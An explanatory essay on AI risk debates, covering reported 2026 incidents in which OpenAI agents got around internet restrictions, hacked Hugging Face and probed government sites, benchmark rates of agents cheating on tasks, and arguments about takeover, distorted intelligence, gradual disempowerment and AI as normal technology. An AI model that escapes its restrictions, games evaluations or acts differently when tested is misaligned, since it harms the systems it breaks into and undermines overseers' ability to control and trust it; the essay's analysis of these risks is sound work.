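OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause, its first over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). That pause ended on October 1. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI expects to have to pause again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

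These are individual cases, and most come from tests that pushed the models hard. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives a better idea of how common misbehaviour is. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by using a loophole to score well without doing the work. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and two of Google's newest models cheated in 8 and 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a wider range, with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

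Even the best rate would matter to a firm that used agents heavily. If an agent cheated in 0.8 percent of its runs at work, and the runs were independent, the firm would have a 55 percent chance of at least one case of cheating in a hundred runs. Still, the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is partly good news, because some developers have evidently found ways to make cheating rare, and have done so in some of the most capable models.

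More than a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, which came out in February 2026, before the summer's incidents. It found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A low cheating rate could therefore mean that a model is honest, or it could partly reflect the model recognising the test. The report also judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ones, such as working on their own for long periods.

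### How much do the incidents prove?

They strongly support the premise that training does not reliably produce the intended goals. The agents' own logs show that they sometimes knew the rules they were breaking. Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor* (2026), the Norwegian version of an essay by Daron Acemoglu, quotes one log from the Hugging Face attack. The agent noted that using outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but it decided to continue, adding that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were doing the same.

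The incidents also show, on a small scale, how power can be useful for a goal that has nothing to do with power. The agents needed information to do well on a test, and they needed access to someone else's computers to get it. On a US Department of Education website, OpenAI agents found developer keys for retrieving government data, although according to Condon they collected only public information. Such intrusions are serious, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents aimed to keep their access once they had finished, or to use it against people in general.

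The evidence favored the optimists most on the premise about recovery. People discovered what had happened, stopped the agents and changed the training, and the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. But this was not a demanding test, because the agents were probably not capable enough to prevent people from stopping them. Some of the incidents on government websites also took place in the summer but became public only in late September. If people take weeks to notice what a system does in minutes, it can do a lot before they stop it.

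Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a more pessimistic inference, that a model which cheats when little is at stake is likely to cause more trouble when the stakes are high. There is some experimental support for this in research that Anthropic published in August, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But such misbehaviour is still a long way from seizing power. It would be more worrying if agents repeatedly resisted correction, or kept hidden access they did not need for the task, and did so outside tests that encouraged it.

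Safety researchers reply to people who find no such evidence that a system planning a treacherous turn would look harmless, so good behaviour does not prove that it is safe. That is true, but anyone who relies on this reply alone could never discover that they were wrong. The incidents have made the dispute somewhat easier to settle because they concern the early steps of the argument, where failures are visible. They show that capable agents sometimes break rules to reach a goal. It is still unclear whether people will remain able to stop them.

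### Superintelligent, or distorted?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia, he reasoned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Weak models do this by cheating on tests. Much more capable models could get better scores by deceiving the people who grade them or by taking over the grading altogether.

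Two months earlier, Acemoglu (2026) had started from almost the same observation and reached a very different conclusion. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* argues that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, because they train their models towards crude numerical targets such as user satisfaction, engagement and the share of tasks completed. This training predictably leads to cheating, concealment, flattery and confidence in wrong answers. Acemoglu adds that social media companies did great harm by pursuing rapid growth and a few narrow measures in the same way.

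Acemoglu also suggests that specialized training may make models less reliable. A truly general model would not need special training in programming, law and advanced mathematics, but companies give their models that training, and each round changes the whole model instead of a separate tool built for the job. The model may learn to score well on each measure in ways that distort its performance elsewhere. Acemoglu admits that nobody can be certain of this, because the models are complex and outsiders can see little of how they work. If he is right, though, the models are a "brittle house of cards" that will malfunction more often as people demand more of them.

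Acemoglu suggests that the AI in the Hugging Face attack may have been like a car with a good engine but faulty steering and brakes. Most people, he says, see it as a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel. He sees no convincing sign that better trained and better supervised models would escape human control.

The economist Joshua Gans replied in October that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that safety researchers have worried about this for years (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, is extremely good at carrying out a badly specified goal.

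Gans is right that the argument for loss of control requires only an agent that plans well towards the wrong target, not a machine with a will of its own. The car comparison leaves this out, because a car with faulty brakes doesn't look for a way round the wall in front of it. The agents at OpenAI had a distorted aim, but they looked for a way round their obstacle and found one by hacking.

Acemoglu could still be right about the facts. If training on crude measures damages a model's abilities along with its aims, a badly distorted system would be too unreliable to carry out a long plan against human opposition. It would do damage, perhaps expensive damage, that people would then repair. If training damages only its aims, the system becomes more dangerous as its abilities improve. It is therefore useful to track whether the most capable models also fail most often. Gray Swan's results so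 far give little support to the idea that training damages both, since GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than any other model tested. They also don't fit a simple version of Christiano's worry, in which more capable models game their tasks more often. But a model that cheated rarely, and only when it could do so undetected, would also get a low cheating score.

Acemoglu also asks which humans should choose the goals if AI ought to follow human ones, a question safety researchers sometimes pass over. The interests of the heads of AI companies differ from those of American workers, and differ even more from those of people in poor countries. Gans agrees that this matters, because somebody at a company always chooses what the training rewards. A perfectly obedient AI would solve the problem of control for its owner but leave everyone else dependent on what the owner wanted, which is much closer to the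 old fears about mill owners.

The two economists also disagree about caution. Acemoglu would keep AI within safe areas of use, but Gans thinks this would stop people from experimenting and learning. Gans expects society to manage distorted AI after the fact, as it has always managed distorted people. The comparison works for mistakes that people can correct, but it is less reassuring for a system much more capable than they are. Police and courts can control a dangerous person partly because that person is no cleverer or faster than everyone else combined.

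### Does anyone know how to build superintelligence?

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the argument's first premise. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody has any idea how to make an AI too capable for people to control, or knows whether it is possible. He argues that it would take many more technical breakthroughs, and that making today's language models bigger would not be nearly enough. AI companies reply that their models will find the way by programming better versions of themselves. Newport sees this as the story that Good told in the 1960s, and says it lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

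The lack of a blueprint for superintelligence is less reassuring than it would be for a bridge or a rocket, because AI developers train a model first and find out much of what it can do afterwards. Carlsmith's argument also requires a weaker assumption than the one Newport rejects, since an AI that was far better than people at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it was mediocre at everything else. OpenAI had already judged in August that its unreleased model Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune. Newport's objection is stronger against predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon. If progress towards more general abilities requires several new ideas, three years could easily be too soon, and researchers would have longer to learn how to control what they build.

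Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on negligence. Millions of software developers use similar agents with few problems, but OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many of them with poor containment because it badly wanted a good result on a hacking test. Newport compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would win a navigation contest. In the near future, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such companies.

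This account fits OpenAI's own statement that it had reduced the safeguards. But it also supports part of the argument that Newport rejects. Carlsmith assumes that developers under competitive pressure will run systems they can't fully control, and Newport describes a company doing that for a test score. Careful developers could have prevented the attack. If AI becomes much more capable, people's safety will depend on whether competing companies are more careful with the stronger systems than OpenAI was with these.

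## Could ordinary economic change gradually take power away from people?

People could lose control of their societies without a coup, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe firms, governments and media companies replacing people with AI one job at a time, each time for an ordinary reason such as saving money. Institutions have served people partly because they could not run without them, and each replacement makes people slightly less necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and argue that it could become permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe. If they are right, job losses that each look marginal could add up to a transformative loss of control.

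### Why institutions have needed people

People exert some of their influence deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The rest comes from being needed. A factory owner who doesn't care about the workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and a government that doesn't care about its citizens still loses revenue when they are too ill to work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence. The second kind could disappear without any law or vote to abolish it.

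People would lose economic influence first as workers and then as customers. Someone whose wage has collapsed can't threaten to quit and can't buy much, so firms would have little reason to please them. Competition would also push people out of decisions. A company whose managers approve every purchase its AI makes will be slower than a rival that lets the AI buy on its own, so the company would eventually see those managers as an expense to cut.

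Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops refused to attack the parliament. Drones that reliably obeyed orders would have attacked it. The obedience that safety researchers hope to build into AI could therefore remove one of the oldest checks on rulers, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. Officials would also matter less, because ministers might ask an AI what the law is, have it draft new laws and leave it to apply them. Ministers would still sign everything, but Kulveit and colleagues think governments might come to treat human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk.

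The argument about culture is less obvious. Beliefs that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out, because a society of starving or idle people could not compete with its neighbours. If machines did the work, a society could prosper even while its beliefs harmed its members. Tom Davidson, who criticises most of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts this point. People would also get more of their songs, news and companionship from AI, and whoever makes these has some influence over what people want.

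Two recent papers examine parts of this process. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support and can pay to shift public opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite pushes the public towards an even split, because it then costs less to change the majority later. Competing elites may instead try to unite the public so that no rival can win it over. People in this model keep the vote, but the elite has more say over how they use it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines whether today's AI assistants leave individual users with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. Taking an AI's advice does not by itself count as either. These harms are much milder than the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and a person can recover from them.

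The problems in the argument are connected because people usually use power in one area to fix trouble in another. Underpaid factory workers voted for labour laws, and citizens with bad governments went on strike or read newspapers that criticised those governments. If AI weakened people as workers, voters and audiences at the same time, they would have less to fall back on. Firms that had replaced their staff could spend the savings on lobbying and on persuading the public that handing over more decisions to AI was sensible.

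### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a government that gets its income from AI with one that gets it from oil. Most governments get richer when their people do, so they have a selfish reason to build schools, run honest courts and keep workers healthy. A ruler with oil income can do without these things. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on governments and companies, because it would give them income that does not depend on ordinary people.

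Some oil states fit this account, but others don't. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it, saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison that shows this is wrong about Oman. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income from 1995 to 2014, just over $8,000 per person a year, and an autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109.

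The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute the difference to what rulers feared. Oman's government faced a credible threat of revolt and provided public services to placate its people. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler who provides services to prevent a revolt can withdraw them once people are no longer dangerous. AI surveillance and armed drones could make people much less dangerous to rulers.

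Norway has handled oil wealth better. It has saved its oil revenue in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. But it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Research cited by Drago and Laine found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strongly democratic did not. This offers some hope for countries that are well governed before AI revenue arrives. Norway is still only a partial test, because most Norwegian adults work and oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

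Some people dispute the resource curse itself. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that the experience of Norway, Chile, Australia and the United States does not support the idea that more oil and gas must mean less manufacturing. AI may also be less profitable than oil, since competitors can build a rival model but not a rival oilfield. On the other hand, even an oil dictator needs people to guard the wells, while a state that relies on AI might not need human guards.

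### Twenty years of budgets

Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions each bring in about a quarter of tax revenue, according to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026). Company taxes brought in 11.5 percent in 2022.

A hypothetical country starts with roughly this mix. Over twenty years its economy doubles in size, while labour's share of income falls steadily from 60 to 20 percent. Throughout, the government takes 30 percent of wages, and consumption taxes bring in 12 percent of GDP. To keep total revenue at 34 percent of GDP, it raises taxes on AI firms and other owners of capital.

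| | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 141 | 200 |
| Total wages | 60 | 57 | 40 |
| Taxes on wages | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Taxes on consumption | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Taxes on AI firms and other capital | 4 | 14 | 32 |
| Total revenue | 34 | 48 | 68 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 53% | 35% | 18% |
| Share of revenue from capital | 12% | 29% | 47% |

No single budget would look alarming, and the government ends up richer. Workers' pay after tax falls from 42 to 28, but the government could easily make up the loss with benefits of 14, because its revenue has grown by 34.

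But the government now has less reason to do so. At the start, a policy that raised wages by 10 percent, such as better schools, would bring in 1.8 in extra tax, while one that raised capital income by 10 percent would bring in only 0.4. By year 20 the figures are 1.2 and 3.2. The capital policy starts to bring in more than the wage policy during the twelfth year, even though no one has decided that citizens matter less.

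The firms would also have more leverage. If those paying half of the capital taxes threatened to move abroad, the government could lose 6 percent of its revenue at the start and 24 percent at the end. A handful of firms might be able to make that threat. Growiec and colleagues expect AI income to be even more concentrated than other capital income, because so few companies can afford to train the leading models.

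The table probably understates this dependence. Once people live largely on benefits, a tax on their spending mostly returns the government's own money. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) expects consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages shrink, but only while people do most of the consuming. If autonomous AI systems later kept a growing share of output for their own purposes, the government would have to tax their capital directly. Taxing it too much would slow its growth, while taxing it too little would leave people with nothing. In a simple version of the problem, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent a year. This assumes that people can still make the AI systems pay the tax.

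Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, rejects the premise and advises governments not to change their taxes on the assumption that labour income will decline. If Long is right, the country's tax mix will stay close to the one in the first column.

### Would the owners pay or repress?

The country could afford to be generous in year 20, but whether it is depends on whom its government answers to. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model a government that answers to the owners of capital. Workers can revolt, and if they succeed they take the capital permanently. Each worker knows only roughly how strong the regime is and has to guess how many others will join in. Automation makes revolt more likely because it lowers wages relative to the returns on capital, so workers give up less by revolting and gain more if they succeed. Individual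 firms ignore this danger and automate more than owners as a group would like.

In the model, the government can restrain automation, share the proceeds or repress the workers. Repression costs a fixed proportion of output however unequal the society becomes. Sharing gets more expensive as automation advances, because it takes larger payments to keep people from revolting, so repression becomes more attractive to the owners. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive, the economy ends up repressive, sometimes after a period of sharing. If it starts as a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup.

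The result depends heavily on that assumption about costs, and the historical evidence is mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while US authorities compensated striking coal miners in 1902 and 1943. The model is also a poor fit for Oman, where a serious threat of revolt apparently led to better public services. Still, the assumption may be too optimistic about the future, because repression has always required an army willing to carry it out and AI could make it much easier.

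### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Gradual change could also end in disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and large, like the AI takeovers that safety researchers usually describe. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption, which people usually treat as ordinary social problems. For example, years of AI-assisted fraud might leave people distrusting their banks and the news. An attack on the payment system that a healthier country would have withstood could then start a panic that nobody could calm.

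Kulveit and colleagues describe a different ending, in which society need not collapse and might be very rich. But in both accounts, a catastrophe can begin without an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity.

Jones points out that the weak links that delay the gains from AI may also speed up the harm. Suppose an economy relies on ten equally important services, such as power, payments and transport, which substitute for each other as poorly as diagnosis and nursing did in the hospital example. If AI makes one service ten times as productive, total output rises by 10 percent. If an attack cuts one service to a tenth of its normal level, total output falls by 47 percent, and if the service stops altogether, total output falls to zero.

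Real economies do better than this for a few days, because people improvise. Clerks write receipts by hand and engineers open valves manually. A company that has replaced these people with AI has also lost its backup. If many companies rely on the same few models, one fault could disrupt several of them at once.

### Would people let it happen?

Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole would lose its economic power. People would own the AI systems and receive the income, and they could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could copy them so cheaply that wages would fall towards the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Most people might still end up with very little while a few had a great deal, so Davidson sees the main danger as an extreme concentration of power among humans.

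That would be little comfort to everyone else, and the owners' position may be less secure than it looks, because people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the King, who has no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Shareholders could likewise receive dividends from AI firms whose decisions they could neither understand nor change. The comparison with the monarchy is imperfect, though, because English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

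In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's both leave out open conflict of this kind. In Jedlička's view, both include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow it down, so society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Jedlička expects movements to form for and against AI and countries to take different paths, perhaps well before AI can do what people fear. Rulers have blocked machines before. Acemoglu and colleagues retell a story about the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it because the poor needed the work.

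This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, since people can lose a conflict. A government that followed Vespasian's example might also fall behind less scrupulous rivals, both economically and militarily.

Democracy depends on more than the bargaining power of workers. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the fear that AI-run companies will accumulate too much power by arguing that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Norway's oil fund is evidence that voters can hold on to a large source of income that few of them work to produce. But pensioners live among working people who run the elections, the courts and the police, and nobody has yet tried democracy in a country that needed hardly anyone's work. Brookings' *AI's economic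 peril to democracy* warns that inequality alone could damage democracy by giving elites more influence, even if elections continue.

The hardest objection for Kulveit and colleagues comes from Davidson, who asks how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if AI really follows its owners' wishes. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders, who are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

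The answer depends partly on whose wishes the AI follows. A ministry's AI might serve the ministry rather than the minister, and a company's AI might pursue growth that no individual in the company particularly wanted. Leaders could also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as wealth and power for life in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals who refused it could fall behind. Davidson tried to construct the best case for the theory and found it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies, and the public gradually comes to prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. But the case still requires somewhat misaligned AI, so it supports a narrower claim than the original one.

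Handing decisions to AI is not always a loss either. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI could govern more competently and less selfishly than people do, and that refusing to let it might be a serious mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A city that lets AI run its traffic has not lost power if it can still replace the AI or change its instructions.

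Davidson expects people to deal with these problems as they appear, because slow changes leave time to notice them. In the imaginary country, every year's budget shows where the money comes from, so people can see that change happening. But if the country loses the people who know how to run the courts, the payments and the power grid without AI, probably nobody will notice until something fails.

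## Why do some researchers call AI a normal technology?

Some researchers expect paid work to continue and people to keep control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and remain a tool that people direct. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology in their sense can still have enormous effects. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

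Kapoor and Narayanan describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also don't try to predict what will happen once AI is far more advanced than it is today. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

### Why it could take decades

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish several steps between a laboratory result and a change in society. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the steps with software.

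| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Unreliability, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Habits and skills |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Company structures, laws and social norms |

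Suppose these stages take 1, 3, 6 and 15 years for some use of AI, or 25 years in all. If AI made invention, the first stage, ten times as fast, the total would still be about 24 years. For this reason, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) advises readers not to change their minds about the thesis because of one breakthrough or one disappointing model.

The electric motor shows why the last stage can take so long. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a central shaft, and the machines stood in a line along it. Owners who just replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* explains that the large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines to follow the flow of materials through the factory. That required new equipment and a new layout. It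 also gave workers more autonomy, so owners had to hire and train them differently. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

Steam was also slow to produce gains. A 2025 article from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that they came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

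Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at about 50 uses of software that makes important decisions about people by predicting what they will do. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

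Safety also limits how fast developers can learn. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of practice and improvement, but they needed more than twenty years because they could not put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road and learn from the crashes.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that the number of people who have tried AI is a poor measure of its spread. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

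### What would people want from it?

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues that AI might not keep growth high even if it spread quickly. She points out that most studies of AI examine how much more an economy could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for. New technology adds to growth only when it meets a need. Once it has met that need cheaply, growth has to come from somewhere else.

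Coyle's examples are books and lighting. In the fifteenth century, scribes took about two years to copy an illuminated manuscript, and Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were making millions of books a year. A scribe might have expected printing to drive growth from then on, yet it now accounts for 0.5 percent of the British economy. In the middle of the nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of the economy.

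This is the weak-link argument applied to customers' spending, which moves to whatever is still scarce. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way while people pay more for trust, good relationships and handmade goods.

The history is better evidence that things shrink as a share of the economy once they become cheap than that growth will be slow. After books and light became cheap, only people could do the work that came next. If AI could do that next work too, output could keep growing fast even as each task AI already did became a trivial part of the economy.

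### Capability and power

Developers usually show progress with benchmarks, standard tests that a computer can mark. Kapoor and Narayanan think these tests lead people to overestimate how useful AI is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards remembering and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well. Preparing a court filing requires judgement about strategy, and good lawyers can disagree about the right answer. Automating such work would change the profession most, but AI's ability to do it is also the hardest to test.

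They also think that writers on superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better tools and more knowledge have given them vastly more power. If AI is another such tool, the useful comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. The researchers expect few tasks to turn out like chess, where a grandmaster working with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves.

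Many safety researchers assume that very capable AI will gain a lot of power, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead stop it from gaining much power, whatever its goals. They borrow methods from other branches of engineering, such as giving each program access only to what its task requires, making actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers like the ones that halt trading when share prices crash. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them.

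Kapoor and Narayanan predict that this kind of supervision will make up a growing share of human work. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring machines, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Office workers might similarly spend their days telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking the results. Kapoor and Narayanan expect firms to want this supervision anyway, because poorly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes.

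"AI as Normal Technology" forecasts that much human work will shift to supervising AI, but it doesn't show that there will be enough supervising for everyone whose tasks AI takes over. The paper lists having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones as a promising way to control AI. If that works well, machines could do much of the supervising too. Even if people kept the job, one person might supervise a hundred agents.

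### Why they prefer resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience (helping society withstand the misuse of AI) over nonproliferation (restricting who may have powerful models).

One reason is that harmful requests to an AI model often look the same as harmless ones. Suppose a criminal asks an AI to collect public information about an employee and then to write a friendly, persuasive email. A marketing department could make both requests. An email filter, a browser warning or a well-trained employee can stop the phishing attack whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

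Their fullest case for resilience is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He accepts their view of the economy so far but thinks the dangers are abnormal, because AI develops abilities that even its makers did not expect. He thinks this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling a model.

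Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear controls work, to the extent they do, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no equivalent. Its basic techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can use. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to license new models and ban freely downloadable ones, and it would face constant pressure to go further. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, these controls would fail all at once, and society would be unprepared.

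Some history also supports their view. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, companies fixed their software faster and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not ration computers. Free programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed human experts for years, but they have helped defenders more than attackers. The US government did try to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps.

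These researchers expect the transition to involve some difficulty. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended against cyberattacks. The researchers also admit that the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires, which is partly why giving orders to a few AI companies looks attractive.

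The argument for resilience is strongest for attacks that happen often and do limited damage, because defenders can learn from each one. It is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, where society might not get a second attempt. The two approaches can also work together. A delay of a few months is valuable if hospitals and software companies use it to fix the security flaws that a new model can find. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this when they say that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

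### Common ground with *AI 2027*

Two weeks before the essay appeared, a group including Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. That November, three members of the group joined Kapoor and Narayanan in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk, which sets out what both sides believe.

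Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agree that if developers built such a system and put it to use within ten years, the result would not be normal. When AI automated one task, people would no longer be better than AI at switching to another.

The thesis depends on strong AGI not arriving soon. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn by doing real work in the world, which would limit how fast it could learn.

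The two sides also agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not run critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Both thought it would be dangerous for a company to carry out a rapid series of AI improvements in secret.

### How critics reply

AI might be able to reorganise a workplace around itself, which a motor could not do. It could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft the new procedures and teach the staff to use them. If AI halved the length of every stage in the earlier example, the total would fall from 25 years to 12.5. An AI that could do a remote worker's entire job would require even less reorganisation, since firms already know how to take on someone who works by email.

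Kapoor and Narayanan again answer that such an AI would first need years of practice in the real world. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind slow forecasts, asks what would follow if AGI "can't be developed in an ivory tower". A reader of the joint statement doubts that practice is scarce, given how many sensors, AI products and people are already online. How quickly an AI can learn from practice probably differs by field. An AI that writes software can run it and find its mistakes within seconds, but one that designs drugs has to wait to see how patients respond.

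Another objection is that AI can be dangerous before anyone outside the company that develops it starts using it. Kapoor and Narayanan say that risks come mainly from using AI rather than from developing it. In their reply to Thompson, they admit an important exception for attackers, who don't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Developers may be another exception, since OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

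AI companies can also adopt their own products unusually fast. Their employees understand the technology, much of their work is software, and no regulator has to approve each use. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites a report that Anthropic's model Claude writes 70 to 90 percent of the code the company uses to develop its next models. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, described self-improvement in the broadest sense as "a present phenomenon".

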